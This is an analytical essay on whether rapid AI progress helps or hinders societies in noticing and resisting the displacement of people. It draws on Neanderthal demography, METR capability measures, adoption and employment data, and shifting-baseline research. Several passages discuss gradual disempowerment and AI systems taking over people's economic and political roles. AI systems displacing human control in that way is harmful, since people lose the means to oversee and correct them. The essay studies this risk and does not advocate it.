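# Does rapid AI change help societies notice and resist displacement, or does it outrun their response?

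## Displacement over thousands of years and displacement within a lifetime

Neanderthals, a human population that lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had spread into the same lands. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes cite this episode when they ask whether AI systems could replace people. Displacement here means the loss, to AI systems, of the economic, political and cultural roles through which people influence what happens, including paid work (job displacement). The most obvious difference is speed. Neanderthals disappeared over thousands of years, while many who expect AI to displace people expect it within a lifetime. They disagree about whether that speed would help people notice and resist displacement or leave them no time to do so.

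### How long the replacement took

*Homo sapiens* reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago and shared the continent with Neanderthals for at least 5,000 years, according to *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024). Local overlaps were often shorter. *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap* (Djakovic, Key and Soressi, 2022) estimates that the two groups overlapped in France and northern Spain for 1,400 to 2,900 years. Archaeologists are unlikely to find remains of the very first arrivals or last survivors, so the study used the spacing of 66 radiocarbon dates to estimate when they probably lived. It leaves open whether the two groups ever met there.

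The pattern also varied by region. Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues (2023), in *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe*, divided the continent into 16 regions and dated the stone-tool industries that archaeologists attribute to each group. Along the lower Danube, the two groups' industries overlapped for at least 4,800 years. In a quarter of the regions there was no overlap, because the Neanderthals had gone before *Homo sapiens* arrived, so the Neanderthals there could not have seen themselves being replaced.

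A decline that geneticists call rapid can still last many human lifetimes. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) uses DNA that passes down the maternal line to infer a "rapid decline" in effective population size between about 44,500 and 42,000 years ago. (Effective population size is the number of breeding individuals that would account for the genetic variety in a sample, not a headcount.) That decline took about 2,500 years, or more than sixty consecutive lifetimes of forty years each.

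Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, recovered DNA from 27 late Neanderthals in Belgium and France and found no sign of mating between close relatives and no build-up of harmful mutations over time. This seems to conflict with the decline that Fotiadou and colleagues infer, but the two results can be reconciled because Fotiadou and colleagues follow the maternal line across Europe, while Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues rely largely on the rest of the genome in one region. Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, quotes one of the geneticists, Benjamin Peter, saying that this population "does not seem to be dying out". Neanderthals living at the time had neither Peter's genetic data nor his knowledge that they would die out, so a decline would probably have been even harder for them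 to notice.

### A small cause is enough

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* groups explanations of the Neanderthals' disappearance into demography, environment, competition and interbreeding. More than one may be right. The experts who answered the survey in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* ranked demography first, and small population size highest among the individual factors.

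In *Living on the edge*, Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) asked how large a demographic change it would have taken to cause the Neanderthal extinction. Their model starts with 35,000 females in three regional groups. For each simulated year, it draws birth, death and migration rates at random around fixed averages, which the researchers took mostly from hunter-gatherers and great apes. A run counts as an extinction if the population drops below 5,000, which they treat as the point of no return. They then lowered only the birth rate of first-time mothers aged 18 to 20, and ran each version 10,000 times.

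| Fall in first-time mothers' fertility | Daughters per 1,000 such women per year | Runs ending in extinction | Approximate time to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 141.5 | 26% | – |
| 2.7% | 137.6 | 53% | 10,000 years |
| 5% | 135 | 75% | 6,000 years |
| 8% | 130 | 93% | 4,000 years |

The smallest of these changes is a lasting drop of about four daughters a year per thousand young women. In the same model, that birth rate also varies randomly from year to year, with a spread about fourteen times as large as the drop, so nobody counting babies in a few camps could have detected the trend.

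The model shows that a small fall in fertility would have been enough to drive Neanderthals extinct, but not that such a fall happened. Its demographic rates come from other populations, and about a quarter of the runs ended in extinction even with no fall in fertility, so the simulated Neanderthals were already at risk of dying out. The model does count against more dramatic explanations. When Degioanni and colleagues cut adult survival by 10 per cent to represent an epidemic or a war, the population collapsed almost at once. They judge that a die-off from disease would have been much faster than the archaeological record suggests.

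Chris Stringer of the Natural History Museum in London, whom Day also quotes, suggests another undramatic mechanism: Neanderthal groups may have steadily lost fertile members to *Homo sapiens* groups. Neither mechanism requires that one group intended to replace the other.

### What one life would have shown

Some simple arithmetic makes the point about visibility. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of any real population. Suppose that 10,000 people dwindle to one over 5,000 years, at a constant yearly rate *r*. Then

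10,000 × (1 − *r*)^5000 = 1,

which gives *r* ≈ 0.0018, or a loss of about 0.18 per cent a year. Over a life of forty years the share that remains is (1 − *r*)^40 ≈ 0.93. The population shrinks by about 7 per cent.

In a band of thirty, that decline means two fewer people at the end of a lifetime than at its start. A hard winter would cause the same loss, and a few good years would hide it. The decline is even slower in the model of Degioanni and colleagues, where the population falls from 35,000 to 5,000 over 4,000 to 10,000 years, or roughly 1 to 2 per cent every forty years.

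If the same fall, from 10,000 to one, took forty years, the population would lose about a fifth of its members every year and halve every three years, and everyone alive would know it was shrinking.

The calculation depends heavily on a constant rate of decline. If the decline was uneven, with one band dying out and another a century later, some Neanderthals did see a neighbouring valley fall empty. But they would have had no way to connect that local loss with the others. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* says the last Neanderthals "likely never realized they were among the last of their kind". No excavation could confirm that inference, but the arithmetic makes it reasonable.

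### The claim about AI, and two opposite inferences

Forecasts for AI use a shorter timescale. CFG, a European think tank, writes that AI could replicate large segments of knowledge work within a few years. An essayist in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 5*, which collects replies to a question about how people will embrace or resist AI, expects a sharp social and economic dislocation by about 2030. Another contributor (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) worked on the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step without any single takeover, and thinks this could be more likely than not. These forecasts are opinions, and CFG's rests partly on a survey of AI researchers' opinions. Even if the timescale is right, people draw opposite conclusions from it.

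One hopeful conclusion is that people may be better able to notice and resist displacement when it happens within a lifetime. A woman of fifty who has watched AI systems take over her trade, her newspaper and her town hall within twenty years remembers how things used to be, and so do her neighbours. The losses fall on people who still have votes, savings, skills and organisations. When change is slow, the people who see it begin die before it is complete. Rosalie Day, in *The Essays*, warns that future generations may accept displacement by AI "as their lot in life", but that acceptance presumably takes generations to develop, and a fast change would not allow enough time.

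Forecasters give this argument some support, but not enough to establish it. One essayist in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays* expects some people to resist AI over the next decade as a threat to employment, autonomy and meaning, but expects most to oscillate, welcoming the convenience while fearing displacement. People who oscillate have noticed the change, but they may never organise against it.

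The other conclusion is that rapid change prevents effective resistance, however many people are alarmed. To resist, they need something binding, such as a statute, a court ruling, a collective agreement, or an inspectorate whose staff know what to look for. Faster technology does not by itself speed up elections or court cases. Jaak Tepandi, in a chapter of essays that Imagining the Digital Future also published, sees "little hope" that humanity's coping mechanisms will change significantly in the next few decades. If he is right, a society could understand exactly what was happening to it and still act too late.

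The two inferences could both be true of the same decade. Rapid change could make people quicker to notice displacement and more motivated to resist it, while leaving them less time to act. The disagreement is over which effect is larger. Those who welcome the visibility of fast change have to show that earlier and stronger alarm gains more time than the speed takes away. The opposing case depends on showing that institutions cannot act faster even when the people in them are alarmed.

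### Where the comparison fails

The Neanderthals' slow, unnoticed disappearance is poor evidence that rapid change helps societies notice and resist displacement. Neanderthals had no written records, statistics, laws or states, and could not count across generations, so they missed a slow decline. A modern census office would detect a steady loss of 0.18 per cent a year without much trouble. The AI case differs from the Neanderthal case in both speed and institutions, so we cannot tell from comparing them which of the two matters.

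Seeing a change does not give people the power to stop it. A Neanderthal who learned that births were falling across the continent could have done nothing about Europe's food supply, though Degioanni and colleagues suggest food stress as one possible cause. A translator who watches her commissions go to a machine is better informed than that Neanderthal, but her knowledge gives her no bargaining power. She still needs some way to change what her clients do.

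People build AI systems, buy them and decide where to use them, whereas Neanderthals did not make *Homo sapiens*. This gives people opportunities to intervene, but it also gives some of them good commercial reasons not to. Another difference is that the Neanderthals died out, while people could lose their roles and go on living. They could still object, though they might depend on the systems they objected to.

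### Terms for timing a response

Comparing the speed of a change with the speed of a response requires defining when each begins and ends. A change reaches *entrenchment* when undoing it has become so difficult, or its opponents so weak, that ordinary correction no longer works. This can happen well before a displacement is complete, just as the population in the Neanderthal model is lost at the threshold of 5,000, while thousands of its members are still alive.

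The *window for correction* is the time between when a society notices a displacement and when that displacement becomes entrenched. *Response time* is how long the society takes, after noticing the problem, to put a measure in force that changes the outcome, so passing a law that nobody enforces does not count as a response.

Suppose banks in some country begin to hand their lending decisions to AI systems. The public notices in year 4. By year 12, the banks have let go everyone who could do the work by hand, and going back would cost more than any government will pay. That leaves a window of eight years. If the country needs ten years to pass and enforce an effective rule, the rule comes two years too late, even though the public saw the problem well before then. The rule would arrive just in time if the public noticed in year 2 or if the country needed only eight years to respond.

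Some established terms describe what can lengthen or shorten these periods:

- A *warning shot* is an event, harmful but survivable, that reveals a larger danger early enough to act on it.
- *Institutional lag* is the delay with which laws, agencies, schools and customs adjust to a new technology.
- The *pacing problem* is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and oversight meant to govern it.
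- The *Collingridge dilemma* is that early on people can easily change a technology but do not know its effects, and by the time they know the effects it is hard to change.

### The questions, in order

Whether rapid change helps or hurts depends on a chain of questions, most of which need an answer to the ones before.

1. How fast is AI changing, counting separately what the systems can do, how widely people use them and what they actually replace?
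2. Do people notice a change at that speed, and do they recognise it as displacement?
3. When a shocking event occurs, does it lead to action or only to attention?
4. How long do institutions take to put an effective measure in force?
5. At what point does displacement become hard to reverse?
6. Given those times, does a faster change widen or narrow the gap between the window for correction and the response time?
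7. Does the same reasoning give the right answer for displacements that have already happened?
8. If time is short, is it better to slow the change, to speed up the response, or to keep the change reversible for longer?

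## Measuring the speed: what AI can do, how widely it is used and what it replaces

In the bank example, someone first had to build a system that could assess a loan, then the banks began to use it, and later they let go the people who used to do the work. Each step has its own pace, so "the speed of AI" can mean how fast the systems improve (capability), how fast people and firms adopt them (use), or how fast they take over what people did before (replacement). In 2026 these speeds differ greatly. The best-known measure of capability doubles every few months, while the share of American firms that use AI rises by a few percentage points every half-year. Signs of replacement have so far appeared mainly in reduced hiring of young workers, and economists dispute how much of that reduction is due to AI.

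### What the systems can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by a model's *time horizon*: the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human, not how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

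P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the formula gives one half. A stricter standard gives a shorter horizon. With β = 1, for instance, a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

"Half the time" is an average over very different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon (90 minutes to three hours), always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

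*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), using a larger set of 228 tasks, found the same doubling time for the whole period, but only 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. On these tasks, GPT-4, from early 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of more than five hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that the best models have now reached about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Four months is a fair round figure for these later estimates.

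A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) over *m* months. If it doubles every four months, it doubles 12 times during a government's four-year term, growing by a factor of 2^12 = 4,096. If the best systems could do one-hour tasks at the start of the term, they could do 4,096-hour tasks by the end, or about two years of full-time work. This result depends heavily on the doubling time.

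| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in four years | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019 | 6.9 | about 116 times |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 11.2 | about 2,300 times |
| 4 months | Round figure for later readings | 12 | 4,096 times |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 16.4 | about 87,000 times |

The highest of these factors is about 750 times the lowest, and they differ only in which past years are used to project the trend. The calculation is therefore a poor forecast of what systems will do in any given year. But even the slowest trend would take a system from tasks that require one hour to tasks that require nearly three weeks of full-time work within a single term.

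### How far to trust the time horizon

METR has had trouble keeping up with the models. In May 2026 it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took a human eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. In November it published a new set with much longer tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

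The estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than the estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, an error of that size shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months, which hardly matters to a legislature that plans in years.

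Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models passed through this easier range in about 2024, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration, but probably not all of it. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a speed-up in several other measures too, at about the time developers released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

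Most jobs consist partly of such tasks. METR included some in its November tests, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its own capability index, on tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

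Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the broadest case against taking METR's chart to show how AI performs in real work. Naam uses figures that Google and OpenAI have released about their own staff's use of AI to calculate that the systems succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, succeeds at the same rate on tasks of about four hours.

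Part of this gap arises because the people METR times start each task without prior context, like a new hire. Naam cites an estimate that somebody who knows the work may be as much as ten times faster. At ten times the speed, a forty-hour week of work would take four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours and 35 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours. So after this correction, the benchmark and OpenAI's workplace results roughly agree at a success rate of around half, but they disagree much more at 80 per cent. The higher rate matters more for displacement, because an employer whose system fails half the time still needs somebody who can identify the failures.

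### How many people and firms use them

The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks a national sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 per cent of firms had done so when surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026, and that firms expected the share to reach 22 per cent within six months. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share of 17 to 20 per cent from December to early May. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* follows the series to 9 August 2026, when roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI. Small firms far outnumber large ones, so the overall share was probably a little above a fifth, close to what firms had expected.

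The Census Bureau changed its question about AI use, so longer comparisons need care. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains. A bakery that used a chatbot for its bookkeeping might have answered no before the change and yes after it. Anyone who joins the two series will mistake some of the effect of the new wording for growth in AI use.

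If the share of firms using AI rose by four percentage points every six months, it would go from 18 to 50 per cent over a four-year term. METR's time horizon would grow 4,096-fold over the same term if it doubled every four months. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent and a time horizon has no upper limit. Still, a government would conclude from the Census figures alone that change was steady and it had years to prepare, but from METR's chart alone that it had almost no time.

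The share of firms that use AI also understates use in some ways. It was 18 per cent, but 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in another survey, in November 2025, about 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Some of them may use it even though their employer hasn't adopted it. The Census figure also doesn't show how much a firm uses AI. It counts a firm that occasionally drafts a letter with a chatbot the same as one that has handed its whole claims department over to AI, so use within firms can grow for years without changing the figure.

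### What they replace

The most closely watched evidence on job displacement comes from the payroll records of millions of American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no sign of widespread displacement across the economy up to June 2026. But they also found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations, compared with a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

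*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the economists' own summary, gives the figures behind the 19 per cent gap. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of young workers had fallen by about 11 per cent in the most exposed occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. The ratio is 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81, which is 19 per cent below one. About half of the gap is growth that the exposed group missed, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of these jobs have gone.

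Employers caused this mostly by hiring fewer beginners, not by dismissing people, which makes it easy to miss in other statistics. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a café instead still counts as employed, so the unemployment rate would not show that the profession had become harder to enter.

AI may not be the cause, since remote work could produce the same gap between young and old workers in the same occupations. Many of the desk jobs that AI can help with are also jobs that people can do from home, and a firm whose staff work from home may find it harder to train beginners and so prefer to hire experienced people. Iscenko and Millet (2026) also reject the AI explanation as flawed, though they accept that young people in these fields are having a hard time.

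Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested the remote-work explanation by controlling for how easily each occupation can be done remotely. The gap remained, as it did when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations. They point out that employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and is flat or rising where AI mostly assists the worker. Remote work alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

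They acknowledge weaknesses, however. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before many people used generative AI. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring depend more than before on how the analysis is set up. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Those findings support the pattern but don't necessarily show that AI caused it, since ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that year. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

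Payroll data also measure only job displacement, so they are an imperfect guide to displacement in the wider sense, which includes losing influence. An official who signs whatever an AI system drafts has given up much of the influence of her post, but she keeps her salary and title and still counts as employed. Someone else may lose a job to AI but keep their vote, their union and their standing in the town.

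### The case that adoption is slow enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) on the gap between these speeds. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world through ordinary commercial and institutional processes. They hold that inventing methods, developing products and adopting those products each have their own timescale. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give examples: the large language model is a method, an AI code editor is a product, and people who make simple apps with it are early adopters. Adaptation follows, when people and organisations change how they work.

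According to the essay, a better model has little effect on society until somebody turns it into a reliable product and organisations rearrange their work around it. This can take decades in fields where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medicine, because regulators, insurers and managers all want evidence first. On this view, benchmark scores exaggerate how fast the world is changing because they measure progress in methods. If that is right, a doubling of the time horizon every four months is no reason for a legislature to panic. Aalborg University, which teaches the essay in a course on AI governance, summarises its conclusion as the view that existing institutions are sufficient to maintain human control.

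Much of the 2026 evidence fits this account. Three years after ChatGPT appeared, fewer than a fifth of American firms reported using AI, and the share has risen slowly since. There is no sign of a wave of job displacement in the economy as a whole. The best models did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, and OpenAI's figures show that agents are much less reliable in daily work than a chart of 50 per cent horizons might suggest.

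The evidence on young workers fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. If AI did cause even half of that gap, it changed who gets hired in some occupations within four years, while most firms were not using it at all. The average across the whole economy can move slowly while one occupation changes quickly, and people lose their roles in particular occupations. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can still hold, because their timescale of decades applies to high-stakes fields, which mostly don't include customer service and programming. But institutions may have decades to prepare for AI in surgery and only a few years in a call centre. According to a review of the essay in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the argument also does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, including labour displacement.

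### Use inside the AI laboratories

Adoption has been much faster inside the companies that build AI. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September. The heaviest-using tenth used about $23,000 worth a day or more. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press account of the same report, says that use per researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" a day. The Census series does not capture such a rise, because it counts a firm like OpenAI as one "yes" however much its use of AI grows.

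Heavier use does not prove faster progress, and OpenAI sells the tools whose popularity it reports. Its agents' results were also uneven. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The best outside check is METR's eleven-week study of internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at up to twelve times, but METR treated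 this as very weak evidence.

The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Even a modest effect would weaken the argument from slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor treat slow adoption as a limit that applies after invention. But AI laboratories both invent and adopt the technology, so faster adoption there leads to better models for everyone else, even if others are slow to use them. Laboratories also face few of the usual obstacles to adoption. A hospital must satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors before using an AI system, whereas an AI company can give its researchers a new model the day training finishes.

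## Judging whether people will notice

A society can start correcting a displacement only after noticing it, and in the bank example, noticing two years earlier would have been enough for the rule to arrive in time. Research suggests that people easily miss gradual change, which is the main reason to expect fast change to be more visible. But some of the same research shows people getting used to new conditions within about five years, and AI could take longer than that to displace anyone.

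### Why slow losses come to seem normal

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly gave the best-known explanation of why slow losses come to seem normal in a short 1995 essay on what he called the "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it first knew as natural and measures later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and their smaller size becomes the new standard. This can happen without anyone being careless or forgetful, because the scientists who remember larger stocks retire. A *shifting baseline* is this tendency to judge change against recent experience.

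Pauly offered an argument but no data. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, he recalls that a journal editor needed something to fill a page and that he wrote the piece quickly. Later interviews with 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where stocks had fallen steeply over 60 years, supplied data. Asked which species and fishing sites had once been abundant but were now depleted, old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers did. Old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs.

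That decline took place within living memory, which is a problem for the hopeful argument about AI because it relies on people who remember how things used to be. The old fishers remembered, but few of the young ones appreciated that large fish had ever been common. Living witnesses help little if newcomers don't believe them or never ask. A graduate who joins an office where AI writes every first draft may not see that as a loss, whatever her older colleagues tell her.

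Baselines can also shift within one person's lifetime. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) uses 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted the posts that mentioned weather in each county each week and compared the counts with that week's temperature and with the county's temperatures at the same time of year over the previous 15 years. They adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

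People commented more on weather that was unusual for the place and season, but this effect faded as the weather recurred. Temperatures 3°C below the local 1981–1990 average drew no extra comment once a county had experienced them at that time of year for more than five years in a row. Moore and colleagues estimate from this pattern that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and that the period two to four years earlier counts most.

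To check whether people had stopped commenting because the cold no longer bothered them, the researchers scored the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, which suggests the conditions still made people unhappy after they had stopped remarking on them. If AI displacement works the same way, a lack of public complaint ten years from now would be poor evidence that people had come to terms with it.

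Moore and colleagues then applied their estimate to projections of a century of high emissions. The United States becomes much hotter than the fixed 1981–2010 baseline. But because people's own baseline moves, the average year is only slightly warmer than they expect, and about a quarter of years seem cooler.

The comparison with AI has limits. Moore and colleagues say the link between commenting on the weather and holding an opinion about the climate is not straightforward. They also expect storms, floods and fires to be harder to get used to than average temperatures. Weather also varies a great deal from year to year, which hides the trend. The closure of a translation agency doesn't reverse in this way, so displacement by AI may be easier to notice.

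### Whether the change comes in steps

Two changes can happen at the same speed but differ in how noticeable they are. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about an imaginary town with cold winters and a lake, and analysed data from 766 of them. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw only whether the lake had frozen in each of those years. The researchers made the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

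People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, against 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen temperatures. In a second experiment, neither graph contained a sudden shift, but 73 per cent of those who saw a lake graph said theirs did, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw a temperature graph.

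To explain this, Liu and colleagues wrote a statistical model that searches a series for the point at which its pattern changes. When the series consists of temperatures, the model can treat a slow rise as ordinary variation between warm and cold winters. When it consists of frozen and unfrozen years, a cluster of unfrozen years looks like the start of a new pattern. The lake graph may also have moved people more because a frozen lake means skating. When the researchers gave the same graph duller labels, they found that emotion explained part of the effect if the trend was unclear but made little difference if it was clear. The main result held up with records from five real lakes (7.8 against 6.7) (*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025).

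This suggests that people will notice some kinds of displacement much sooner than others. Losing a job or a town's only newspaper is a clear yes-or-no change, like the change in the lake. Political influence usually shifts by degrees, like the temperature. If the share of a council's decisions that an AI system drafts rises gradually from 10 to 60 per cent, no single year stands out. Job displacement can also be hard to see when employers hire fewer people, because each applicant knows about her own rejection but not about the thousands of others.

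Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the participants saw eighty years of data in about two minutes. People in a real town live through the winters one at a time, so the experiments are better evidence about how to present a trend than about whether people living through it would notice it.

For years the most direct evidence that people tolerate gradual change came from an experiment on cheating. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and asked them to approve or reject someone else's estimate of the amount. Participants earned 4 per cent of any estimate they approved, but risked a $5 penalty if a random check found it more than 10 per cent out. Half saw estimates that stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14, while the others saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached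 $14. Over the last six rounds, the group that saw the sudden jump approved 24 per cent of the inflated estimates, and the group that saw the gradual rise approved 52 per cent.

The result should not count as evidence here, even though it fits the shifting-baseline idea very well. On Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers report on work they published with Gino, Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper that did not confirm the original results. He no longer stands by the paper's claims, and he says he never had the raw data for any of its four studies.

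### The claim that speed makes change visible

If people miss slow change because they compare the present with a recent past, the same change should be easier to notice when it happens over fewer years. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He assumes that human cultures are very changeable, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. On these assumptions, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, even without AI. People normally die before their descendants become so strange, but with fast enough change these descendants "may well overlap with us" and be more powerful than we are. Hanson considers a future in which one decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand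 years would at today's rate.

*What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) argues that an economy dominated by AI might grow far faster than today's, so living people might see changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. Even if they had enough wealth to live comfortably, they might no longer be central to running civilization. They would be replaced within a single lifetime, whereas the replacement of the Neanderthals took thousands of years.

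Hanson expects people to resist AI-driven change if they see it coming. He thinks they have put up with large changes mostly because they could not picture them in advance, and would have voted against most of them if they could. He says the public got an unusually vivid picture of a nuclear-powered future about fifty years ago and in effect voted against it. He thinks ChatGPT and similar systems have given people another such glimpse, and that "the world may well vote to stop this change". Advocates of resistance expect the same reaction, but Hanson sees it as a danger to progress.

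His evidence is thin, though, consisting mainly of his four decades among futurists and their audiences, plus the nuclear case and a brief mention of genetic engineering. He also describes people reacting to an imagined future rather than noticing a change already under way. People frightened by ChatGPT in 2023 had not yet seen it displace anyone. A commenter on the post rejected the diagnosis altogether, saying that he and many of his friends welcome new technology but think superhuman AI in particular could end the human race. Speed is not the main problem for people like him, and a slower version of the same change would frighten them too.

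### Getting used to a fast change

A baseline that moves within a few years might seem to defeat Hanson's argument, because people could get used to fast change as well. Some arithmetic shows that this is only half right. Suppose a change proceeds in equal yearly steps and takes *T* years in all. Suppose also that people compare the present with the average of the period from two to eight years ago, as Moore and colleagues' estimate roughly implies. The middle of that period is five years ago, so once the change has been going on for eight years,

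perceived gap = 5/*T* of the whole change.

| Length of the whole change | Share that falls within a forty-year life | Gap people perceive at any one time |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 200 years | 20% | 2.5% |
| 40 years | 100% | 12.5% |
| 20 years | 100% | 25% |

Faster change leaves a larger gap between people's baseline and present conditions. If people noticed only gaps of a tenth or more, they would notice any change that took fifty years or less and miss all slower ones. To this extent, the claim that speed helps people notice change holds even when their baseline moves.

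But the gap does not keep growing. In a twenty-year change, people perceive a gap of a quarter in year 9, when less than half of the change has happened, and the same gap in year 18, when nine-tenths has. Once the change stops, the gap shrinks to nothing over eight years. On this model, public alarm lasts about as long as the change does. A movement that organised only after the change was complete would have to persuade people who were already getting used to it.

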